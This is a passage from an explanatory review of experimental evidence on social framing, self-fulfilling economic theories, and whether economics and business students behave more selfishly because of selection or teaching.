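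Later experiments have mostly found smaller effects, and some have found none. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023) includes a review of them. In three later prisoner's dilemma experiments that compared a community name with a financial one, the community name changed cooperation by:

- 18.5 points among 448 players (Ellingsen and colleagues, 2012);
- 10.7 points among 204 players (Columbus and colleagues, 2020);
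- minus 8.9 points among 52 players (De Haan and Van Veldhuizen, 2015).

Weighting the three by number of players gives a crude average of about 14 points, less than half the original figure. The effect is even weaker in larger groups. Brandts and Schwieren (2009) found practically no difference when groups of four played a public goods game once.

The researchers who reviewed these studies also ran an experiment with 188 participants in Zurich. They used the public goods game described earlier, calling it the Community Game, the Wall Street Game, the Environment Game or the Game. When people played once, they gave on average between 10 and 12 of their 20 points under every name. Contributions differed only when people played ten rounds, with new partners each round. They then averaged 11.2 points in the Community Game and 7.4 in the Wall Street Game, although first-round contributions had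 been similar.

The name seems to have mattered mainly for people who had shown concern for others in a separate test. Under the Community name, they gave 76 percent of their points in the first round and 67 percent in the last. Under the Wall Street name, they gave 49 percent in the first round and 28 percent in the last. These differences are less certain than they look, because the researchers ran only two sessions under each name. Players kept meeting others from the same session, so a few stingy players early on could have discouraged everyone else in it. The effective sample would then be closer to two sessions per name than to 48 independent people.

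A game's name might make people care less about each other, or only expect less of each other. Ellingsen and colleagues tested this with a version of their experiment in which the players moved in turn, so the second player knew what the first had done instead of having to guess. If the name changed how much people cared, it should have affected the second player too. It did not, which suggests that the name works by changing what people expect.

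An odd result from Edward Cartwright and Michalis Drouvelis supports this reading. In their working paper, *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), players contributed more in the Wall Street Game than in the Community Game, but the difference disappeared once they took account of what players expected from each other. In the published version, *Social framing effects in leadership by example* (2024), contributions were lowest when the game had the Community name and the leader was called "first mover" instead of "leader". The leaders gave less, and the others followed them. So a friendly name does not reliably make people cooperate, because its effect depends on what players think it means to the others.

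These experiments are rather indirect evidence about teaching. Nobody in them learned a theory, and reading a label on an instruction sheet is hardly comparable to taking a degree. But if words can change expectations, a course that tells students what to expect from people presumably can too.

### How expectations can confirm themselves

A change in expectations may be enough to make a prediction come true. In the prisoner's dilemma from the earlier table, players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose one player feels guilty about defecting against a cooperator, and the guilt lowers her payoff by 3. Defecting then gives her 5 − 3 = 2, less than the 3 she gets from cooperating. She feels no guilt about defecting against a defector.

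Let p be the chance, in her opinion, that the other player will cooperate. Cooperating is worth 3p to her on average, and defecting is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. She therefore cooperates if

3p ≥ 1 + p, so p must be at least 0.5.

Suppose that in a group of 100 people, 80 are like her and 20 are purely selfish. If the 80 expect most people to cooperate, they all cooperate, and they find that 80 percent of the group does. If a lecturer persuades them that only 30 percent of people cooperate, none of them will. They then see nobody cooperating, and may conclude that even the lecturer's estimate was too high.

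The lecturer's prediction has come true, even though nobody has become more selfish. All 80 would still feel guilty about cheating a cooperator, but they no longer meet any cooperators. The self-interest model now predicts everybody's behaviour correctly, but it is still wrong about the motives of 80 people in 100.

This only works with the right mixture of people. If 60 of the 100 were purely selfish, at most 40 percent would ever cooperate. The other 40 would discover this after a few rounds and give up, whatever anyone had told them. Teaching might speed up the collapse but would not cause it. And if everyone cared enough to cooperate whatever they expected others to do, teaching them that people are opportunists would have no effect.

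### Felin and Foss's objection

Felin and Foss deny that a false theory can make itself true for long. They argue that "theories affect reality when they are true" and that reality and human nature both limit what a theory can bring about.

Felin and Foss's best example of a theory that did not make itself true is perfect rationality. Economists have taught that people are self-interested and, in many models, that they know every option open to them and can work out all the consequences. Generations of students have learned this without gaining those abilities. Felin and Foss ask why teaching would make people selfish but not perfectly rational. They answer that self-interest may be a real human motive that economists described rather than created.

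Ferraro and colleagues have a good reply, which is that people can decide to put profit before other things, even though they cannot decide to know everything. A student who is taught that clever people look after themselves can start doing so immediately. They add that people who believe rationality is advantageous might adopt tools that make them more rational. Black's price sheets were arguably such a tool for the option traders, who had been relying on rules of thumb.

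Felin and Foss draw on research about teachers to argue that human nature limits how far a theory can make itself true. In a 1968 study, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers that certain pupils were about to make great progress. They had picked the pupils at random, but reported that those pupils improved more than the rest. Felin and Foss cite later work by Lee Jussim and others, who found that such effects are usually small and fade with time. Teachers' expectations match pupils' results mainly because teachers judge their pupils fairly accurately, and when they misjudge a pupil, they correct their view after seeing the pupil's work.

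Felin and Foss think that false beliefs about people generally get corrected in this way. A pupil who is good at arithmetic will go on getting sums right whatever the teacher thinks, at least for a while, so the teacher has evidence to learn from. In the example of the 100 players, however, that evidence disappears as soon as people hold the false belief, because those who would cooperate stop doing it. A player who wanted to test the belief would have to cooperate first and would probably end up with nothing. The shopkeeper who is afraid to stop searching bags has the same problem.

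Felin and Foss also object that Ferraro, Pfeffer and Sutton treat people as "mindless" and easy to fool. In their view, depositors who join a run on a sound bank are acting sensibly on poor information and will change their minds when they learn more. This is fair to the depositors, but the bank may fail before they learn more. Ferraro and colleagues answer that a self-fulfilling belief does not require anyone to be irrational, and they cite a model by the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. For example, a few cement companies might each believe, wrongly, that they are too small to affect the price. Each would then produce more as long as the price covered the cost of another ton. Together they would push the price down to that cost, which is what they would expect in a market full of small companies. They would all have behaved sensibly, and they could not learn from the price that they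 were wrong.

Some of Ferraro and colleagues' other replies are weaker. They write that if human nature were fixed, there would be no reason to teach economics, but people can learn how tariffs work without their nature changing. They also cite a 2002 experiment in which Joshua Aronson and colleagues persuaded African-American students at Stanford that intelligence can grow, and the students then earned higher grades. Much larger trials of the same idea since then have found small gains, which suggests that beliefs about people can matter, but not that they can fundamentally change anyone.

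### What a theory needs to fulfil itself

Both sides came to agree that not every theory can make itself true. In their reply, Ferraro and colleagues set out what they think a theory needs:

- people must know the theory and be able to act on it;
- they must change their practices, and sometimes their buildings and machines, to match it;
- the theory's supporters must have the power to bring those changes about.

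Ferraro and colleagues trace economists' power back to the Smoot-Hawley tariff of 1930. About a third of the members of the American Economic Association signed a statement against the tariff, but President Hoover signed the bill anyway. They say the economists then resolved never again to be so easy to ignore.

Agency theory seems to meet all three conditions. Business students learn it, companies have changed executive pay in line with it, and investors had the power and a motive to support it. This shows that agency theory could have fulfilled itself, but not that it did. The requirement that people know the theory is too strict for the institutional route. In the furniture shop, only the manager has to believe that people are selfish, and the staff only need to know how they are paid.

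Marti and Gond thought a "success bias" had kept earlier researchers from learning enough about the conditions under which a theory makes itself true, because those researchers had mostly studied theories that had done so. Marti and Gond divide the process into three steps and name two conditions that make each step more likely. Their account of the options market follows the same steps.

| Step | What makes it more likely | What happened with options |
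|---|---|---|
| People try out the theory. | Tools for using it, and powerful early backers | Black sold price sheets, and finance professors and trading manuals recommended the formula. |
| They get results that surprise others. | Results that others can see, and few people working to undo them | Traders watched each other closely and saw the formula's users make money. Rivals could not easily bet against positions they did not know. |
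| Most people change what they do. | Discontent with the old way, and convinced users who explain the results | Traders who relied on the old rules of thumb lost heavily when share prices surged in April 1978. Textbooks taught the formula. |

This better explains why perfect rationality never came about. A company that tried to act as if it knew everything would make as many mistakes as its neighbours, so they would see no reason to copy it.

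Marti and Gond's model fits self-interest theory less well. They say that a theory spreads when people see something they did not expect, and Miller and Ratner found that people already expect more selfishness than there is. If a manager pays himself too much, people are not surprised, so they have no new reason to believe agency theory. Surprises are more likely to help a hopeful theory. Marti and Gond mention restaurants that let customers pay whatever they like. If these made more money than ordinary restaurants, rival owners might come to think better of their own customers.

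Marti and Gond's other historical case is also a hopeful theory. From about 1870, some American employers came to believe that workers would be more productive if they lived better, and built them houses, schools and libraries. By 1900 many of the country's largest companies had programmes of this kind. A journalist who visited George Pullman's factory town in 1883 thought that the sight of its streets in the evening proved Pullman right about human nature. That judgment was somewhat premature, because in 1894 Pullman cut his workers' wages but not their rents, and they began one of the largest strikes in American history. Marti and Gond set out to correct for success bias, but they count the theories in both of their historical cases as successes. To find out which of the six conditions matter, researchers would also have to study theories that had powerful backers and good tools and still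 failed.

### When the prediction still fails

So far, "self-fulfilling" has described both a formula that came within 1 percent of the right prices and a name that changed cooperation by a few points. In *The Significance of Self-Fulfilling Science*, Lowe (2018) asks what the word should mean when a theory changes behaviour but its prediction is still wrong.

In a simplified version of a well-known public goods experiment, the strong form of the self-interest model predicts that people will give nothing to the common pot. Suppose that people who have heard this prediction give 20 percent of their money, and people who have not give about 50 percent. By Merton's definition, the prediction has not fulfilled itself, because a false belief must become true and people still gave something. The philosopher Matthew Kopec proposed a looser test, by which a prediction only has to become more likely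 to come true when it is announced. The effect is tiny by that test, because it remains almost unthinkable that a whole group will give nothing.

Yet most people would say that something important had happened, because the average gift of those who heard the prediction is now 20 points away from it instead of 50. Lowe therefore suggests asking whether the world fits a theory better than it would have if nobody had used it. He calls this better fit "increased conformation". A theory can become more accurate in this way and still be wrong, so the concept suits the charge that teaching makes opportunism more common.

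Felin and Foss worried that if theories can create their own evidence, there is no independent truth left to test them against. Lowe cites the philosopher Uskali Mäki's reply that economists are part of society, so it is no mystery if their work affects it. A doctor's gloomy prognosis may make a patient worse, but other doctors can still find out whether it did.

Lowe admits that his definition doesn't specify how to measure fit, and an average can hide differences between people. A group gives 20 percent on average if everybody gives 20 percent, but also if 60 people in 100 give nothing and the other 40 give 50 percent. The self-interest model is wrong about everyone in the first group, but in the second it is exactly right about 60 people and no more accurate than before about the rest. An employer would want to know which group he was hiring from. Williamson's theory of a dangerous minority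 would apply to the second group, although the dangerous people would now be the majority.

Lowe's example is also tidier than the experiment it is based on. In 1981, Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames compared economics graduate students, who gave about 20 percent, with other groups, who mostly gave between 40 and 60 percent. They did not tell some people about the prediction and keep it from others. The economics students had chosen their subject, so Marwell and Ames could not say how much they would have given if they had studied something else.

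## Do economics and business students behave more selfishly than others?

On average they do, at least in games played for small sums. But the difference depends a good deal on the game and on which other students they are compared with, and several researchers have found no difference or the reverse.

### Thirty-two graduate students in Wisconsin

Most later researchers start from the comparison in Marwell and Ames's *Economists Free Ride, Does Anyone Else?* (1981). According to an editorial, *Experimental approaches to public economics* (2005), Marwell, a sociologist, meant the title as a challenge to economists. He and Ames ran twelve versions of a public goods game by post and telephone. In the basic version, they gave each of 32 high-school students 225 tokens and told them they belonged to a group of 80. A token was worth one cent to a student who kept it. A token in the common fund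 earned an average of 2.2 cents for the whole group to share, so the giver got back less than 0.03 cents. The students still put in 42 percent of their tokens. The twelfth version had the same rules but doubled the money, and its players, 32 first-semester economics graduate students, put in 20 percent.

Later accounts often give a higher figure for everyone else. *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (Frank, Gilovich and Regan, 1993) gives 49 percent, an average across versions with different rules. The 42 percent figure is a better comparison because those students played by the same rules as the economics students. The doubled stakes probably do not explain the gap, since high-school students who had played before gave 47 percent at the same stakes. But when Marwell and Ames multiplied the original stakes by five, high-school students gave only 28 to 35 percent, depending on the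 analysis. The gap may therefore be smaller at higher stakes, unless economics students would also have given less.

Thirty-two players on each side are too few to measure the gap precisely. If the economics students varied as much as the high-school students, the results are compatible with a true gap anywhere from about 7 to 37 percentage points.

Graduate students also differ from high-school students in many ways besides studying economics. Frank and colleagues object that the economics graduate students were mostly men, whereas half the high-school students were girls, and that men cooperate less in such games. The sex ratio is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Even if all 32 economics students were men, sex alone would produce these averages only if men gave 20 percent and women 64 percent. Marwell and Ames noticed nothing in their players' backgrounds that distinguished generous players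 from the rest. A bigger problem is that no graduate students from other departments took part, so one can't tell whether economists or graduate students in general were unusual. Gerlach (2017) reports in *The games economists play* that at least one later attempt to replicate the result failed.

### Bargaining and bribery

Carter and Irons (1991), in *Are Economists Different, and If So, Why?*, compared 92 students in the ultimatum game, with $10 to divide. Economics students proposed to keep about 71 cents more than other students did and would accept about 74 cents less, according to a review of the field, *University students, economics education, and self-interest* (Miragaya-Casillas, Aguayo-Estremera and Ruiz-Villaverde, 2023).

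Only the first of these differences looks like selfishness in the everyday sense. The self-interest model predicts that people will accept low offers, but doing so doesn't hurt the other player, who would get nothing if the offer were rejected. The differences were also modest. A student's subject and year together accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in either role, so many economics students must have been more generous than many students in other subjects.

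The procedure also raises doubts. Frank and colleagues point out that whoever scored better in a word game became the proposer. Someone who has learned that wages reflect productivity might think a good score had earned him a bigger share. In *Are economists rational or just different?*, James, Saroka and Benjafield (1999) add that the students only imagined what they would propose and accept. When James and colleagues had Canadian students play for real, 12 of 14 proposers offered an even split.

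Björn Frank and Günther Schulze (2000) tested something closer to ordinary dishonesty. They asked 161 students to recommend a plumber to a student film club. The plumbers who charged the club more also paid the student more for the recommendation. Economics students (including those in agricultural economics) made significantly more corrupt choices than the others.

### How consistent is the gap?

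Miragaya-Casillas and colleagues found 29 studies that compared economics or business students with others on measures related to self-interest. By their count, 18 of the studies (62 percent) found that the economics and business students were more self-interested, by a statistically significant margin. They also give a figure of 86 percent, but it apparently includes studies in which the difference was not significant, so the lower figure is safer. They are not always consistent about individual studies either, naming Carter and Irons among those who found no difference but then reporting significant differences from the same experiment.

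A count of significant results does not show how large the gap is, and journals may be more likely to publish studies that find a gap than studies that don't. An overall average would also be hard to interpret, because the studies measure such different things, from tipping and voting to how much people value power. Miragaya-Casillas and colleagues judged that 72 percent of the studies had a high risk of bias from the way researchers picked participants. More than three quarters of the papers did not report participants' age and sex, and one sample had 16 people. Two years later, in *Are Business Students More Self-Interested Than Law Students?* (2025), Miragaya-Casillas, Aguayo-Estremera and Ruiz-Villaverde still considered the debate open because the results vary so much.

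Not every study has found economics students more selfish. Hu and Liu (2003) found that they cooperated more than others in a sample of 255 students. Anthony Yezer and colleagues (1996) left addressed envelopes containing $10 in American classrooms, 32 in economics classes and 32 in others. Students returned 56 percent of the envelopes from the economics classes and 31 percent of the rest. In Zurich, Meier and Frey examined real donations by more than 37,000 students to two university funds. Business students gave less than others, but economics students did not, a difference that is lost when researchers group the two subjects together. Daniele Girardi and colleagues, quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, found economics students slightly less generous at the start of a term but more inclined to repay trust, though neither difference was precisely estimated.

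Researchers also disagree about whether the gap exists among men or women. Cappelen and colleagues (2015) compared 375 students and found a clear gap only among women. James and colleagues had 33 Canadian students play the prisoner's dilemma and found that women in economics and psychology defected equally often, while men in psychology were unusually cooperative. With so few players, that pattern could easily be due to chance.

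How selfish economics students appear may depend on whom they are compared with. In James and colleagues' experiment, economics and business students defected more than psychology students, but not reliably more than students of other subjects. James and colleagues concluded that the psychology students might be the unusual ones. Only six students came from other subjects, so this is little more than a suggestion, but the choice of comparison group is a problem in larger studies too.

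*Do Fields of Study Shape Social Preferences?* (Petersen, Sonnabend and Weibler, 2025) analyses a 2010 experiment in which 218 business and social work students in Berlin divided money in six variants of the dictator game. In their first week, business students left the other person 39 percent on average, and social work students left 46 percent. People in dictator games usually give slightly under 30 percent. Some of the six variants encourage giving, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but these business students do not seem especially selfish. They gave less than the social work students, who had just chosen a career in helping others.

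### Caring less or expecting less

The earlier example of the guilty player helps to show whether a student who defects in the prisoner's dilemma cares little about the other player or only expects the other player to defect. Suppose that guilt lowers her payoff by g instead of 3 when she defects against a cooperator, and let p again be the chance, in her opinion, that the other player will cooperate. Cooperating is still worth 3p to her, but defecting is now worth (5 − g)p + (1 − p). If g is greater than 1, she cooperates when

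p ≥ 1/(g − 1).

If a student defects, an observer learns only that her p is below this threshold, which could be because p is low or because g is. Asking her for p narrows the range of possible values for g. If one student expects cooperation with a probability of 0.8 and still defects, her g must be below 2.25. If another defects but expects cooperation with a probability of only 0.3, her g could be as high as 4.3, so she may feel far guiltier about cheating than the first student would.

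Researchers can also hold expectations constant by telling players what the other person will do. Frank and colleagues asked students whether they would defect against someone who was certain to cooperate. In a class made up mostly of economics students, 58 percent said they would, compared with 34 percent of other students. Different expectations about the other person can't account for this gap, because everyone was told that person would cooperate. However, the question was hypothetical, and only 72 students answered it.

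Gerlach measured expectations in a game for real money, although he paid only 21 randomly chosen players. He recruited 165 undergraduates at a British university, of whom 42 studied economics, 60 arts subjects and 63 sciences. In the game, a proposer has £12 and offers part of it to a receiver. A judge, who has £7, sees the offer and can either accept it or pay £2 to veto it and divide the £12 as she likes. Every student took each role in turn. Before making any decision, the students said what offer they expected to receive, and at the end they said what offer would be fair.

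| | Economics | Arts | Sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average offer | £2.83 | £4.75 | £4.79 |
| Offer they expected from others | £2.88 | £4.21 | £3.98 |
| Offer they considered fair | £5.06 | £5.27 | £5.32 |
| Mentioned fairness when explaining their offer | 48% | 67% | 59% |
| Vetoed an offer that was lower than they considered fair | 16% | 48% | 60% |

The economics students had much the same idea of a fair offer as everyone else, but they expected less from other people. Gerlach estimates that these lower expectations explain about 53 percent of the gap in offers. The difference in sex ratio explains very little of it. Men offered 84 pence less than women on average, and the share of women was 20 percentage points lower in economics than in arts, which would account for only about 17 pence.

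That leaves nearly half of the gap. Economics students offered almost exactly what they expected others to offer, while arts students offered 54 pence more than they expected and science students 81 pence more. It is also hard to explain by pessimism why economics students seldom vetoed. Gerlach thinks it does explain this, because people who don't expect others to follow a rule are less willing to pay to enforce it. But a judge can see the offer, so she has nothing to guess. A simpler explanation is that the economics students were less willing to spend £2 on fairness between two other people.

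Gerlach also concludes that economics students were about as concerned with fairness as the others, because the difference in how often they mentioned it was not statistically significant. But 48 percent of economics students mentioned it, compared with 63 percent of all other students combined, and a sample with 42 economics students could easily miss a real difference of that size.

Students' low expectations of others may also be a result of their selfishness rather than its cause, because people tend to assume that others are like themselves. A student who means to offer £2 may therefore expect others to offer £2. Gerlach asked about expectations first to reduce this problem, but he admits that students could have decided on an offer as soon as they read the rules.

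Even so, pessimism among economists is probably real. Marwell and Ames asked six economists and a sociologist, all prominent in the field, how much players would contribute in one version of their game. One economist declined to answer. Most of the others said that theory predicted contributions of zero or almost zero. Their own guesses averaged about 20 percent, but the players gave 51 percent. The economics graduate students gave 20 percent, about what the experts had expected of players in general.

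Espín, Correa and Ruiz-Villaverde (2022) point out in *Economics students* that what students expected of others should not have mattered in Frank and Schulze's experiment. The Berlin students also did not have to predict how anyone would react to their decisions. Economics or business students were more selfish in both cases, so at least some of the gap seems to come from differences in how much students care about other people.

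Espín and colleagues surveyed 600 students in Granada to see whether economics and business students care less about others and are more likely to believe that people are selfish. Students rated their agreement with two statements on a seven-point scale. The first was that they worried less about how much money they had than about other people having less. Economics and business students were roughly 13 percentage points less likely than the others to choose 4 or more. The second was that fewer people will be willing to work if unemployment benefits rise, and here they were roughly 15 points more likely to choose 4 or more. Espín and colleagues treat agreement with the second statement as a sign of believing that people are selfish, but concede that it may instead reflect a view of the labour market or of politics.

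Students may also defect because they think it is the right answer. *Economists are different?* (Collins, 2012) recounts Robert Frank's suggestion that economists may treat these games as an IQ test. A student who has learned that defecting is "rational" might defect to show that she knows it, and asking her what she expects of the other player would not reveal this. Some evidence counts against this explanation. Only two of Marwell and Ames's economics students could name the theory behind the experiment, Gerlach chose a game that students were unlikely to know, and students would not have learned from a textbook that they should take a bribe from a plumber. But more than a third of Marwell and Ames's economics students would not say what a fair contribution was, or gave answers too complicated to classify. They may not have thought the task had anything to do with fairness.

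The best check is to watch people who don't know they are being studied, since they won't treat the choice as a puzzle to solve. Economics students returned more of the envelopes than other students did, and in Zurich they donated no less. But Bauman and Rose (2011) examined donations by 8,743 American students to two campaign groups and found that the economics students gave less.

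## Does the teaching cause the difference, or was it there before?

At least part of the difference exists before the first lecture, and in the largest study most of it does. Whether teaching adds to it is harder to establish. A short lesson can make students more selfish for a few minutes, but researchers who followed students for a semester or longer have mostly found effects they could not distinguish from zero.

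### Telling selection from teaching

The easiest way to detect a selection effect is to test students before their first lecture. If new economics students already give less than new arts students, university teaching cannot be the reason, although economics lessons at school might be.

Many researchers look for a teaching effect by comparing first-year students with final-year students, but these are different people. If the most generous economics students switch subjects after a year, the final-year class will be more selfish even if nobody has changed. Following the same students avoids this problem, but students change for reasons unrelated to their courses. For example, they get older, and they may have less money to give away in December than in September.

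Researchers therefore also follow students who take some other course, and compare the changes in the two groups. They call this difference-in-differences:

effect of teaching = (E₂ − E₁) − (C₂ − C₁),

where E₁ and E₂ are the economics students' averages before and after the course, and C₁ and C₂ are the comparison group's averages at the same times. Suppose that economics and nutrition students each divide $10 in the dictator game in September and again in December.

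| | Average gift in September | Average gift in December | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | $2.50 | $2.00 | −$0.50 |
| Nutrition | $3.50 | $3.20 | −$0.30 |

Economics students gave 50 cents less in December than in September, and the comparison group gave 30 cents less. The formula gives −0.50 − (−0.30) = −0.20, so the course lowered giving by 20 cents. The other dollar of the $1.20 gap in December was already there in September. Comparing the groups only in December, or looking only at economics students, would overstate the course's effect.

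Researchers usually get the same figure from a regression:

yᵢₜ = αᵢ + γ·Postₜ + β·(Econᵢ × Postₜ) + uᵢₜ.

Here yᵢₜ is what student i gives at time t, Post is 1 in December and 0 in September, Econ is 1 for economics students, and u is random variation. The fixed effect αᵢ accounts for everything about a student that stays the same. In the example, γ is −0.30 and β, the teaching effect, is −0.20.

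The method assumes that without the course, the economics students' gifts would also have fallen by 30 cents. Ifcher and Zarghamee (2018), in *The rapid evolution of homo economicus*, give reasons to doubt such assumptions. Economics students may join a business fraternity or start buying shares, which could also change how much they give, and the students who sign up for economics may be the ones its lessons influence most. Only randomly assigning students to the course would fully remove these worries.

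A study can also be too small to rule out a large effect. A 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the estimate plus or minus two standard errors, is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. When researchers report no significant effect, they mean that this range includes zero, but it may also include a large effect.

### Two instructors at Cornell

Frank and colleagues made the best-known case that teaching is partly to blame. They had 267 students play a prisoner's dilemma for money. Students met in threes, talked, and then chose in private whether to cooperate with each of the other two. Two cooperators got $2 each and two defectors $1 each, while a lone defector got $3 and the other player nothing. Economics majors defected 60 percent of the time and other students 39 percent. After allowing for sex, year of study and the version of the game, the gap was 17 percentage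 points, with an interval from 2 to 32.

In one version of the game, students could promise each other to cooperate, but the promises were not binding. Even so, economics majors defected only 29 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for other students. Breaking promises for personal gain is part of what Williamson meant by opportunism, so by this measure the economics majors were hardly more opportunistic than the others. But the published percentages imply that only about 14 economics majors played this version.

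To look for a teaching effect, Frank and colleagues compared younger and older students who could not make promises.

| | First two years | Last two years | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics majors who defected | 73.7% | 70.0% | −3.7 points |
| Other students who defected | 53.7% | 40.2% | −13.5 points |

Defection was only slightly lower among economics majors in their last two years than among those in their first two. The drop was 9.8 percentage points larger among other students. But judging from the percentages, the sample included only about 39 economics majors, 19 in their first two years and 20 in their last two. With so few, the true effect could be anything from a fall in defection of roughly 20 points to a rise of roughly 40. The study also compared different students rather than following the same ones over time.

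Frank and colleagues surveyed the same students about honesty in September and again in December. They asked what a business owner would do if a supplier shipped ten computers and billed for nine, and whether a stranger would return a lost envelope containing $100. They also asked how likely the students themselves would be to report the error or return the money. The students came from three introductory classes at Cornell. Instructor A, who worked on game theory, stressed the prisoner's dilemma and how the need to survive works against cooperation. Instructor B, a specialist in the economic development of Maoist China, put less weight on this material but assigned a mainstream textbook. The third class studied astronomy.

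More students gave "less honest" answers by December in A's class than in B's, and more in B's than in astronomy. We would expect this order if teaching the self-interest model made students less honest. But half of the questions were about other people, so a student could count as less honest just for thinking worse of strangers. Frank and colleagues also reported only how many students' answers became less honest. If one class answered more carelessly than another, more of its students would change their answers in each direction, even if the class average stayed the same.

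### Letters with cash in them

Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996), in *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?*, used unpublished figures shared by Frank and colleagues to show that, of the two economics classes, A's had started out considerably more honest than the other. This is hard to reconcile with Frank and colleagues' statement that the two classes started from virtually the same averages. A class that scores unusually high by chance in September will tend to score closer to normal in December, whatever its instructor says. Neither side tested whether the changes at Cornell were larger than chance would produce.

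Yezer and colleagues repeated the survey at George Washington University in two introductory economics classes, a biology class and a psychology class, with 130 to 175 students in each. Averaged over the four questions, the stated probability of honest behaviour fell by 2.0 points in the economics classes and 0.2 points in the others, a difference of 1.8 points. This estimate is small but imprecise. On the question about other business owners, the economics classes fell by about 5 points relative to the others, and the reported significance levels suggest an interval from a fall of about 13 points to a rise of about 3.

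An extra question showed why a comparison group is necessary. Students chose between a future in which Japan's economy grew much faster than America's and one in which both grew more slowly but America came out ahead. Over the semester, the share who preferred America to come out ahead fell from 61 to 56 percent. It fell in all four classes, so the drop could not simply be credited to lectures on the gains from trade. Yezer and colleagues suspected that the cause was the national debate over the North American Free Trade Agreement, which Congress voted on that autumn.

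Their main point was that surveys measure candour as well as honesty. A student who admits that she might keep the money may be more truthful than one who denies it. They therefore ran the envelope experiment described earlier, using only advanced classes. Each envelope held $10 and a note about repaying a loan. Students returned 56 percent of the envelopes left in economics classes and 31 percent of those left in other classes.

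In the survey, students had put their own chance of returning $100 at 68 percent on average, and a stranger's at 25 percent. The overall return rate for the envelopes was 44 percent, so students seem to have thought too well of themselves and too badly of others, although the envelopes held much less than $100.

The envelopes are good evidence against treating economics students as dishonest, but they provide little evidence about the effect of teaching. The 25-point difference in return rates has an interval from almost zero to nearly 50 points. Yezer and colleagues also acknowledged that they could not separate the effect of what students had learned from differences in who took advanced economics. Perhaps economics was harder and attracted more conscientious students. Lectures could have made these students less honest and still left them more honest than the psychology students.

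### Small donations in Zurich and Seattle

A much larger sample comes from the University of Zurich, where students renewing their registration each semester could tick boxes to give about $4 to a fund for needy students and about $3 to one for foreign students. In *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?*, Frey and Meier (2003) analysed 96,783 such decisions by 28,586 students.

New students decided whether to give to the funds before they had attended a lecture. Of those starting economics or business, 68.0 percent gave to at least one fund, compared with 72.8 percent of other new students, a gap of 4.7 points (interval 1.5 to 7.9). The gap among students at all stages was 6.9 points, so about two-thirds of it was there at the start. Economics and business students also took the same courses for about two years before choosing between the subjects. During those years, 73 percent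 of those who later chose economics gave, compared with 61 percent of those who later chose business, a difference the shared courses can't explain.

Frey and Meier tested for a teaching effect using fixed effects on the 7,129 students who changed their decision at least once. They found no significant effect of an extra semester of economics. For a student with a 68 percent chance of giving, the estimated effect is a fall of half a percentage point per semester, with an interval from a fall of 1.8 points to a rise of 0.7. Even with so many students, the estimate can't rule out a gradual decline. If the fall were 1.8 points per semester, eight semesters would take that student from 68 percent to about 53. The average effect across all students would be smaller, because three-quarters of them never changed their decision in the period.

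One of Frey and Meier's estimates points towards a teaching effect. Among the students who changed their decision, those in other subjects became more likely to give after their first semester, while economics and business students did not. The difference is statistically significant and resembles what Frank and colleagues saw at Cornell, where other students became more cooperative and economics majors stayed much the same. Frey and Meier do not treat it as an effect of teaching, and it could have other causes. For instance, arts students may make friends faster and feel more generous towards fellow students once they know some. The raw percentages for the whole student body also show no such divergence.

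The choice of comparison group matters here too. When students entered the main part of their degree, giving fell by 7.5 points among business students relative to arts students, and by 8.0 points among veterinary students, who presumably heard very little about the self-interest model. The fall among business students is therefore weak evidence that their courses reduced giving.

Students at the University of Washington in Seattle could add $3 to their bill to support WashPIRG, a left-leaning activist group, or a group that lobbied for affordable tuition. Bauman and Rose (2011), in *Selection or indoctrination*, tracked students' donations and economics courses over time. According to an article by Bauman, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *On School's Function*, about 5 percent of economics majors gave to WashPIRG in a typical quarter, compared with 8 percent of other arts and sciences majors.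 For the tuition group, the figures were 10 percent and almost 15 percent.

Bauman and Rose concluded that economics majors gave less because of a selection effect. They found a teaching effect only among students who took economics courses without majoring in the subject. According to Guptara's (2011) summary, these students' likelihood of giving fell by 2 percent after an introductory course and by 3.7 to 7.9 percent after an intermediate one. If those are percentage points, the falls are large, since so few students gave. If they are proportions of the original rate, an introductory course would lower giving only from 8 percent to 7.8 percent.

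Oddly, economics classes affected only the students who took the fewest of them. Majors may have been less generous to begin with, and so had less room to change, or they may have changed before they declared their major. The donations also went to political groups, so a student who learned in class to doubt the case for subsidised tuition might stop donating to a group that lobbies for it without becoming any more selfish.

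### A lesson lasting a few minutes

Experimenters can assign students to short lessons more easily than to degrees. Ifcher and Zarghamee had 276 students at Santa Clara University in California play four games with stakes of up to $20, read a randomly chosen lesson on a screen, and play again. Of these students, 87 read that economists assume people are self-interested and try to maximise their payments, and saw this reasoning applied to the prisoner's dilemma and the ultimatum game. Another 100 read a neutral lesson on how economists design games.

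| Decision | Change after self-interest lesson | Change after neutral lesson | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer in ultimatum game | −$4.06 | −$0.61 | −$3.45 (−4.59 to −2.31) |
| Lowest offer accepted | −$1.90 | −$0.72 | −$1.19 (−2.15 to −0.23) |
| Gift in dictator game | −$1.78 | −$0.35 | −$1.43 (−2.41 to −0.45) |
| Contribution to public good | −$1.00 | −$0.38 | −$0.62 (−1.76 to 0.52) |
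| Defection in prisoner's dilemma | +23 points | +11 points | +12 points (0 to 24) |

The dictator game is the most revealing because the lesson did not mention it and the other player can't retaliate. Students therefore had no new strategy to learn and no reason to revise their guesses about anyone else, yet they gave over a third less than before. In the ultimatum game, students who had learned to maximise their payments made offers so low that other players rejected a third of them. They earned $9.46 on average, slightly less than the $9.73 earned by students who had read the neutral lesson.

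Students may simply have followed instructions. The lesson, titled "How to play games such as those you just played", described how people *should* decide. Ifcher and Zarghamee reply that lecturers have the same kind of authority over students, which is fair. But the students played again within the hour, so the experiment can't show whether they were less generous a week later. There is some reason to doubt that they were, because those who had already studied economics or game theory reacted about as strongly as the rest. If their earlier courses had had a lasting effect, the lesson should have changed them less.

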